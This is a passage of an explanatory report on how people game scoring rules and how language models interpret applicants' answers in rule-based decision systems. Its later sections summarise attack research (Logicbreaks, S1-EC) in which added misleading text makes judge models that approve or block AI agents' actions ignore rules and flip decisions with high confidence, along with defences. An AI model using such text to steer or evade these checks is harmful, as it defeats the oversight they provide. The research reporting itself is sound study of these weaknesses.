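where the benefit is *b* if the rule accepts *y* and zero if it doesn't. Someone whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Someone whom it rejects looks for the cheapest set of facts that it accepts, and presents them if they cost her less than *b*.

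### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a lender wants applicants who score 60 or more, approval is worth $100 to each of them, and each false point costs $10 in effort and worry. An applicant will add up to ten points, because an eleventh would make the lie cost more than approval is worth. With the cut-off at 60, someone who really scores 54 adds six points for $60 and comes out $40 ahead. Someone who really scores 49 would need eleven points, so she doesn't change her answers. The lender therefore accepts people with true scores down to about 50.

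A lender that expects this can raise the cut-off to 70. Applicants who inflate their scores then need a true score of about 60 to reach it, so the lender again approves the people it wanted. But this works only if everyone inflates. The lender turns down a qualified applicant who honestly reports her score of 65. Another applicant with 65 pays $50 to add five points and gets a loan the lender had meant to give her anyway.

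Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on how many applicants are honest. Suppose that true scores range evenly from 50 to 70 and that 70% of applicants never inflate. With the cut-off at 60, the lender wrongly accepts 15% of all applicants. With the cut-off at 70, it wrongly rejects 35%. A cut-off of 65 leads to wrong decisions on 25%, which is still worse than a cut-off of 60. If both mistakes are equally bad, raising the cut-off helps only when more than half of the applicants inflate.

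The costs may also differ from person to person. If a false point costs a practised liar $5 and a nervous one $20, the first can add 20 points for $100 and the second only five, so no single cut-off is right for both.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of such a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to pay to be sure of acceptance, whether or not they would actually pay it. If the lender's qualified applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 80, the burden is zero with the cut-off at 60, $25 at 70 and $100 at 80.

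Milli and colleagues proved that if a bigger improvement always takes more effort or money, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary best rule also places a higher burden on qualified people. An institution can therefore choose any cut-off from the one that ignores gaming to the one that fully counters it. A higher cut-off would hurt both the institution and the qualified people. For disaster aid, the researchers suggest a cut-off between those extremes, because people in need can hardly change anything about themselves, but false claims use up money meant for them.

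The burden also falls unevenly. If members of one group pay $20 a point instead of $10, their burden at a cut-off of 70 is $50 instead of $25, and the gap grows as the cut-off rises. It can grow even when everyone pays the same price, if the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 American credit scores that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They calculated that a stricter cut-off would widen the gap in burden between them. They assumed the price of raising a score by a point rather than measuring it, so the calculation is good evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

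### False reports and real changes

The gaming that Hardt and colleagues describe is "not dishonest or against the rules". In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents then fill the attic with books nobody reads, and they could truthfully report every one.

The same mathematics covers a parent who lies about owning books and one who buys books that nobody reads, since both go to some expense or effort to present different facts. The remedies differ. An inspector who visits the house would catch the lie, but would find the unread books where the form said they were. To deal with unread books, the school would need a better question, such as what the child has read lately.

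The institution should welcome some changes. A borrower who pays off a debt to qualify raises her score but also becomes a safer borrower. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* examines when a rule can lead people to put their effort into this kind of improvement instead of gaming. If any "reasonable" rule can do this, so can a simple weighted sum of the facts. The designer still has to know which facts improve when the person actually improves.

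Another remedy is to leave out the facts that are easiest to manipulate. According to *Strategic Feature Selection*, a paper motivated by American health insurance payments, policymakers often do this, although it is not well understood when doing so improves predictions. In the credit example, this remedy would mean dropping income, the answer that matters most.

### Random checks with a penalty

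The lender can also leave its rule alone and make lying more expensive. Suppose that a lie is worth $500 if nobody detects it and costs the liar $2,000 if somebody does, and that the lender checks a randomly chosen share *p* of all cases. The liar's average gain is

500 × (1 − *p*) − 2,000 × *p* = 500 − 2,500*p*

This is zero when *p* is 0.2, so lying is no longer profitable once the lender checks more than 20% of cases. The method is attractive because the lender can leave almost 80% of cases unchecked.

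The calculation assumes that every check finds the lie, that the lender always collects the penalty, and that a liar who is caught gets none of the $500. The required rate changes a good deal if any of this is wrong:

| Change to the example | Share of cases to check |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The liar keeps the $500 even if caught | 25% |
| The lender collects only half of the penalties | 33% |
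| The lie is worth $1,000 | 33% |
| A check finds only half of the lies | 40% |
| The penalty is $20,000 | 2.4% |

It also assumes that users know the odds and care only about the average result. A cautious person would stop lying at a lower rate of checking, while someone who is about to lose her house may not care about a later penalty. A user who has never heard of anyone being caught may act as if the rate were zero, so the lender has to publicise its checks as well as make them. The penalty also has to fall on whoever enters the answers. At the European bank, which checked documents for a random sample of loans after approval, fining customers would have done little to stop officers who changed the figures themselves.

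The large penalty in the last row of the table allows fewer checks, but it is harsh on honest mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 honest applicants make a typing error that looks like a lie. A lender that checked 20% of them would fine about 20 people $2,000 each. With the larger penalty and fewer checks, it would fine two or three people $20,000 each, so a few people would pay roughly the same total.

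Cai and colleagues doubt that penalties do much good in practice. They cite a report that false information on an American credit application can lead to a prison sentence and a fine of more than $200,000. By the formula above, a fine of that size should make a $500 lie unprofitable even if the lender checked only one case in 400. Cai and colleagues think penalties have limited effect because they are expensive to enforce. They are no more hopeful about rewarding honesty, because a user will still lie if she expects to gain more from the lie than from the reward.

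In the credit example, nobody gains by falsely claiming a low income, so the lender can limit its random checks to people who claim a medium or high one. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines how to choose whom to check. The best policy is simple when the institution accepts everyone above a cut-off, but a good policy is harder to find when a fixed number of places goes to the highest scorers, presumably because the value of a lie then depends on what everyone else reports. Working out whether any policy would make honesty the best choice can take an impractical amount of computing even with two applicants, although the paper identifies conditions that make it manageable for some common types of score.

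### A field experiment in Kenya

An institution that can't check a fact can give it less weight rather than ignore it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested rules of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modeled the experiment on lending apps that decide how much credit to give people based on how they use their phones. Regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they offered payments to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's.

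The participants answered a survey, which gave the researchers their true incomes and other characteristics. They then installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Each week the app randomly gave each of them one of three kinds of task:

- In a control week, they didn't have to change anything. This showed how they normally used their phones.
- A simple challenge rewarded one behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These challenges measured how easily people could change each behaviour.
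- A complex challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were a high earner, or had some other characteristic.

In the complex challenges, some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula and could try different numbers of calls and texts on a calculator. An example formula in the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) starts at 200 shillings, subtracts one shilling for every ten texts sent and another for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, and adds five for every ten calls made.

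The simple challenges showed that texts were much easier to change than calls, and that outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. The researchers assumed that each extra change costs more than the last, so that changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*kd*², where *k* is high for behaviours that are hard to change. If the formula pays *w* for each unit of the behaviour, the person gains most by changing it by *w*/*k*.

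The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated *k* for texts was 0.035, so an average participant should have sent about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which should have led to about three fewer. For outgoing calls, *k* was 0.48, and the robust formula kept most of the standard formula's weight (0.542 cents instead of 0.625).

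People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as people at the 10th. A behaviour that some people change a lot and others hardly at all becomes a poor guide to their incomes, which is the main reason for giving it less weight. If everyone had responded equally, the designers could have subtracted the expected change instead, much as the lender did by raising its cut-off to 70.

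The table shows the typical payment error across all the complex challenges. The error is the difference between what the formula paid and what the person's true characteristics called for.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formulas made their errors 23% larger. An institution that disclosed its formula and switched to a robust one at the same time would have seen its errors grow by only 9.3%. When people could see the formula, the robust rules had an error 11% smaller than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For the income challenge alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. The robust rules also had a slightly smaller error when the formula was secret, but that difference could be due to chance too, though less easily.

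Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well over these short challenges. The formula for high earners rewarded more calls and fewer texts, but participants who had to look like high earners without seeing it made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though these changes may have been due to chance. Across all the complex challenges, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't.

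The rules predicted income poorly even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment under the disclosed rules. The researchers' model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but gaming raised the error much less than predicted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that robust rules lose less from disclosure more strongly than the claim that phone data are a sound basis for lending.

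The result is also hard to apply to an expert system because the participants could only appear to send fewer texts by sending fewer, whereas a loan applicant can inflate her income by typing a different number. If nobody checks, she can lie with almost no effort or risk, so a robust rule would give her answer almost no weight. The lender would then lose the information from honest applicants as well. Random checks could restore some of it by making lying riskier, which would justify giving the answers more weight.

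### When costs are unknown and users learn

Even a designer who knows every cost may not be able to find the best rule. The credit table has 24 possible sets of answers, so there are about 17 million ways to divide them into "accept" and "reject", and a computer could try them all. With ten yes-or-no questions there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, too many to try. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for one family of costs, which includes the price of extra books. On data about spam from a Brazilian social network, it did better than a standard method even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of possible cases grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption,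 there is no fast general method even for finding a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

Designers usually don't know how hard it is for users to change each behaviour either. Few lenders could pay 1,557 people to game their formulas, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given reward. The guesses were only loosely related to the measurements (a correlation of 0.30), but they still helped with one of the two rules examined. A disclosed income rule based on the guesses should have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the measurements and $3.88 for a standard rule, according to the online appendix. The guesses made almost no difference for a rule that predicted intelligence. Both results are predictions from the researchers' model, not results from real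 participants.

If a lender already has a rule, its applicants may already be gaming it. The appendix explains how to estimate their natural behaviour and their costs of gaming it together, but this requires randomly varying how much each fact counts. Two applicants with identical answers would get different ratings for the sake of the research, which a lender might find hard to defend.

Many companies skip all this. They keep the rule secret and update it whenever its predictions get worse. An earlier version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), includes a simulation chosen to show how badly that can go. People respond fully to each new rule before the designer updates it:

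| Rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3,961 |
| After one update | 626 |
| After two updates | 8.4 |
| After 100 updates | 2.1 |
| Robust rule, costs known | 1.9 |
| Robust rule, costs badly estimated | 10.8 |

A robust rule based on poor estimates was therefore much better than the first two rules a company would otherwise have used. If the designer used only the latest data for each update, the rule never stopped switching between relying on the easily changed behaviour and discounting it. The results were less dramatic in simulations based on the Kenyan data. Updating nearly matched the robust rules after about four rounds, but its performance then declined and, for intelligence, eventually fell below that of the original rule.

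Secrecy can also fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's decisions for several months. Once he had worked out its rules, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Risk-averse people should game a rule less when they are less sure of it, since they might go to the trouble of changing their behavior and gain nothing. A lender could exploit this by being vague about its rules, but honest applicants would then know less about how it judges them.

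Users who share what they learn save each other the effort of finding it out. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because it is hard to predict how fast such advice spreads, they suggest raising a cut-off gradually instead of assuming from the start that everyone knows how to game it. Honest applicants then don't face the strictest cut-off while few people are gaming the rule.

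The Kenyan researchers prepared for shared knowledge in another way. They held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed these methods with every participant at enrolment, so the costs they measured were for people who had already had some coaching. They also made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced a secret challenge for the same characteristic. This kept participants from using formulas they had seen, but they could still have told their friends about them.

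## Language models that interpret the user's answers

The systems described so far mostly receive answers as numbers, ticks and choices from a list. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond in ordinary language, lets people answer in their own words or hand over a document. Designers combine such models with rules in two main ways. In one, the model only extracts facts from the user's words, as values such as "income: medium", and a conventional inference engine applies the rules. In the other, the model receives the rules and the case as text and decides the case itself.

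### One sentence, two systems

Suppose an applicant tells the lender in the credit example, "I finished my degree courses in 2019, and driving for a delivery app brought in $4,000 last month." The lender counts $4,000 a month as a medium income. On the most favourable reading, she has a medium income, a job and a degree, so R1 rates her low risk. But other readings are possible:

- If she finished the courses but never received the degree, R3 applies and she is medium risk.
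- If the lender does not count self-employed drivers as employed, R2 applies and she is medium risk.
- If last month was unusually good, or she has not subtracted the cost of fuel, her income may be low. Her rating then depends on whether she has been bankrupt, which she did not mention.

When the model picks the applicant's answer, she won't know that the program has stored "degree: yes" unless it shows her. A form can be just as unclear about what counts as a job, but she picks the answer herself and can see what she picked.

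If the model only extracts the facts, it can misread a value, leave one out or add something the user never said. The engine then applies the correct rule to whatever it receives. A model that decides the case itself can make the same mistakes, and it can also apply the wrong rule to a correct reading. An auditor who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the model misread the answer or applied the wrong rule. However, a model that decides the case can take the words "last month" into account, even though the credit table has no column for them.

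*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives an example of extraction. A trial accepts patients aged 18 or over, and a patient's notes give his age as 52. The model writes "Age = 52", and a logic program checks this against the rule and finds him eligible. If the model writes something the program cannot process, it gets an error message and tries again. But if it wrote 15 instead of 52, the program would find the patient too young without producing an error message. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), which describes a similar design for public services, acknowledges that the engine cannot reject a wrongly inferred value if it has the right type.

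### What carries over from forms

Designers can still limit answers to permitted values by making the model choose from a list. This prevents invalid values, but unless the list includes "unclear", the model must record an ambiguous answer such as "I finished my degree courses" as yes or no. Edit rules work the same way on extracted values as on typed ones.

A language model could also compare what a user writes with what she selects and flag contradictions. *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals* (Tay, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for X-ray requests in a Singapore emergency department that did not compare the two. A doctor could type "cervicogenic headache" (a headache that starts in the neck) as the diagnosis, select an injury as the reason for the X-ray, and still get the result "Indicated". Doctors could also get past the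 diagnosis box by typing a full stop.

Outside records remain the strongest check. A payslip exposes an inflated income whether the applicant lied or the model misread her answer. The lender can tell which happened only if it keeps her original words. If it stores only "income: high", a mistake by the model will look like a lie by the applicant, much as Michigan's averaging of wages made truthful claimants look dishonest.

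A language model can also extract different facts from the same words when a designer changes its instructions. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes rules that clinicians wrote for checking the conversations of mental-health chatbots. The rules use 16 facts about each conversation, and a language model supplies 15 of them. When the designers revised a rule, the outcome changed in 5 of 294 conversations with facts extracted under the model's old instructions, and in 42 with facts extracted under its new ones. Anyone who rewords the instructions therefore needs to test the rules again, even if the rules haven't changed.

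### Does a separate engine make fewer mistakes?

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave language models and a rule engine the same typed facts, so that any difference came from how they applied the rules. The three work for Aethis, the company that makes the engine. One of their tests used an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
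- People aged 60 or over are exempt from this.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. It got the other seven wrong in each of ten runs. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, although the last rule exempts him. Instructions aimed at this weakness cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the cases about exempt veterans.

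When the researchers repeated the test in April, Opus 4.6 got only about one case in 68 wrong, although its name and version number had not changed. The improvement is welcome but awkward for a lender, because a model that can improve without notice can also get worse, whereas an engine with fixed rules gives the same result every time.

The engine matched the answer key in all 225 of the study's main cases, but this proves little about its accuracy, because it ran the rules that defined the right answers. In a more informative test of 949 cases from an outside collection of legal tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three language models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. Newer models have come out since, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed. The engine's consistency is a more lasting advantage. But the main tests gave every system its facts ready-made,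 so they don't show what happens when a model has to extract them from an applicant's sentence.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency patients, found the opposite result for accuracy. It compared two tools that judge how urgently a patient needs care. One used GPT-5.2 for the whole task. The other asked yes-or-no questions along a fixed path, and a statistical model worked out the urgency from the answers. The researchers compared both tools with the urgency levels that nurses had recorded in 10,030 hospital cases, and ran 40 cases 20 times each to measure consistency.

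| | Language model decides | Fixed questions and statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Same urgency level as the nurses | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurses' level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Repeated runs that gave the case's most common level | 85% | 100% |

The structured tool was perfectly consistent, but it was wrong more often. One likely reason for the errors is that it stored every symptom as "yes" or "no", and recorded "no" for any symptom that the notes did not mention. In the 40 repeated cases, 78% of the replies to its questions were "no", and the researchers could not tell how many of these were real denials. MYCIN avoided this mistake 50 years ago by accepting UNKNOWN as an answer. A lender would repeat it by recording "no bankruptcy" for the delivery driver, who never mentioned bankruptcy.

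The comparison does not isolate the effect of a separate engine. The structured tool used an older language model for most of its text, and its urgency levels came from a statistical formula instead of an expert's rules. The nurses had also measured the patients' vital signs, which neither tool received. Still, an engine can use only the kinds of facts its designer included, so in medicine it can ignore much of what the patient said.

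### Text that changes how rules apply

A false answer could lead MYCIN to the wrong rule, but nothing a user typed could make the engine skip a rule whose conditions it had found to be true. When a language model makes the decision, it reads the rules and the evidence as a single text, and the evidence can affect how it applies the rules.

Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Logicbreaks*, a paper first released in 2024, gave a formal account of how this can happen. They took forward chaining as the standard of correct reasoning and divided it into three requirements:

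- A fact stays known once the program knows it.
- The program applies every rule whose conditions hold.
- The program adds a new fact only if some rule concludes it.

They proved that a series of reasoning steps meets all three requirements if and only if forward chaining would produce the same series. Any departure from the rules therefore violates at least one requirement. In the credit example, a model could drop the applicant's bankruptcy from the known facts, skip R4, or conclude that she is low risk when no rule supports that.

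The researchers then showed why a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can fail in these ways. They designed a small transformer that follows if-then rules by adding up the contributions of all the rules that apply. Extra input with a large negative contribution can cancel a fact or a rule. They also trained small networks to follow rules and searched for inputs that would cause errors. These inputs made the networks drop chosen facts in at least 99% of tests and fail to apply chosen rules in every test. They forced a chosen conclusion in 57–77% of tests. The evidence for full-sized language models was indirect. Known attacks produced internal patterns like those the theory predicts, but the researchers did not claim to have explained how large models behave.

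By late 2026, researchers were testing such attacks on models built for quick decisions. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a case, a set of rules and a list of permitted answers, and score the answers in one step without writing any text. Larger AI systems use these models to decide, for example, whether to allow an action. Some of the models also output a confidence level, so that the larger system can send doubtful cases for review.

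The attacker in this study could add text before or after one untrusted part of the case, such as a customer's message or a note. It could not change the original wording of that part, the rules, the permitted answers or the trusted facts. The added text presented misleading evidence for a wrong answer but contained no instructions for the model. Three language models reviewed 400 of the altered cases and classified the correct answer as unchanged in about 97% of them.

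The table shows the share of correct decisions on two sets of tests, before and after the attack. One set covers general decisions, and the other covers whether an AI agent's behaviour is risky.

| Model | General, before | General, after | Risk, before | Risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jev-1.14 | 89% | 18.5% | 83% | 18% |
| jev-1.13 | 84% | 21% | 81% | 14% |
| kev-4B | 76% | 11% | 74% | 9% |
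| Qwen-3.8-flash | 95% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

Across the study's four sets of tests, the attack reduced jev-1.14's accuracy from 92% to 20%. In 57% of cases, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one with high confidence, so a confidence check would not have sent those cases for review.

The attack hardly affected Qwen-3.8-flash, an ordinary language model that writes its answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that its size or design may explain this. They designed the attack for models that score answers, so the result does not show that models that write their answers are safe.

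Wrong decisions did not always cause harm. In one system, jev-1.14 chose which tool to use next. The attack changed 59% of its choices but led to a forbidden outcome in only 24% of tasks, partly because a second model often refused to carry out the next step. In another system, where jev-1.14 approved or blocked proposed actions, the figures were 45% and 17%.

Wang and colleagues tried two defences. One added a reminder after the untrusted text to judge only by the core facts and the trusted rules. The other replaced meaningful answers such as "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral labels. On the general decisions, the reminder raised accuracy under attack from 18.5% to 46%, and the neutral labels raised it to 58%. Both results were still well below the model's 89% accuracy without an attack. An attacker who knew about these defences might also find ways round them.

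Keeping the rules in a separate engine should block part of this attack, since added text cannot cancel a rule that the language model does not apply. The text could still lead the model to extract a false fact, much as planted symptoms misled knowledge-graph systems through an honest analyst. For the delivery driver, one misleading sentence about her work could change "employed: no" to "employed: yes", and the engine would then apply its rules to the false fact.

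Misleading text can come from ordinary users as well as attackers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. When a friend or relative in the description played down the symptoms, the advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). A doctor would also consider such a remark, but should give it less weight than the symptoms.

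### What people leave out

Most of these tests used prepared descriptions, but real people have to decide what to mention. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios to imagine being in. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

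When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66–73%, depending on the model. The participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used the models did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

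Information was therefore lost both on the way to the model and on the way back. The first loss matters more for an expert system that makes the decision itself, because the user doesn't have to pick out the right suggestion.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, and in two others they added wrong suggestions to correct ones after the user gave more details. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.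 Thirty conversations are too few to show how much of the overall loss came from users and how much from models.

The researchers collected their data in 2024, and newer models do well on prepared questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the right level of urgency in 77% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a level in 5% of responses overall and in 8% of the high-risk cases. In the ChatGPT Health study, the level was too low in 52% of emergencies. The way the researchers asked the questions may partly explain that high rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared exam-style questions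 that forced a choice between lettered answers with messages like those a patient might write.

None of these newer studies shows whether people now give the models the necessary information. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real participants. When Bean and colleagues used a language model to play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

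### Asking for what is missing

A program can make up for some omissions by asking about them. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, built a system called ProADA that helps people find out which of 82 New York benefits they qualify for. It works much as MYCIN did:

1. Before the conversation, GPT-4o turns the written requirements for each benefit into a short computer program.
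2. The system runs the program with no facts about the user. The program stops at the first fact it needs.
3. A language model asks the user for that fact and converts her reply into a permitted value.
4. The system runs the program again, and repeats these steps until it reaches a decision.

The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses benefits people qualify for or awards benefits they don't qualify for. With ProADA, GPT-4o scored 55.6. Without it, GPT-4o chose the questions itself and decided from the conversation. That version scored 35.7, slightly below random guessing (36.3), and often decided before it had all the facts. Both versions asked about 16 questions.

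ProADA's higher average came entirely from 25 households meant to resemble the city's population, where it scored 60.8 and GPT-4o alone scored 20.9. On the other 56 households, which the researchers picked to cover as many paths through the rules as possible, both scored 50.4. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might ask better questions without help.

Unlike MYCIN, ProADA cannot recover if a user replies "I don't know." Language models played all the users in this test and almost always answered accurately. Real people would probably do worse, as they did in the medical trial.

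### Showing users and reviewers the facts

A program can also show where each fact came from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this without relying on the model to copy text correctly. The program numbers the passages of a document, the model returns only the numbers of the relevant ones, and the program displays the stored passages. The model may still choose the wrong passage, but it cannot invent one. In the delivery driver's case, a reviewer would see "degree: yes" next to "I finished my degree courses" and could spot the problem.

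Quotations are less useful against omissions, because a missing fact has no quotation to check. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) suggests that omissions can be the bigger problem. A language model listed the legal issues in court judgments, and the researchers compared its lists for 20 judgments with those of two experts. About 93% of the issues it listed matched each expert's, but it found only 60% of one expert's issues and 76% of the other's. The experts did not fully agree with each other.

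Often only the user can tell whether the program has understood her. In the eGovernment prototype, she has to confirm or correct each value the model infers before the engine receives it. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a program for exploring legal and other arguments, shows each proposed fact both as a sentence and in the engine's formal notation, and adds the fact only after the user approves it. Most users could not read the notation, so they would have to rely on the sentence. The program describes its own rules using fixed templates instead of a language model. A lender could use templates for its confirmation messages too, so that the sentence an applicant approves always matches the value in the file.

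There is little evidence on how often people notice a mistake at this stage, but facts the program has filled in are preset answers, which people often leave unchanged. Asking about the decisive facts separately and in different words is probably better. The lender could ask the driver, "Did you receive the degree, or only finish the courses?" She would have to think before answering, whereas she might approve "Degree: yes" after only a glance.

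Confirmation works only if the user wants the record to be right. If the driver has no degree and sees that the program has listed one, she can get a low risk rating by approving a mistake she did not make. The lender would at least have a record of her approval, which makes it harder for her to blame the model later.
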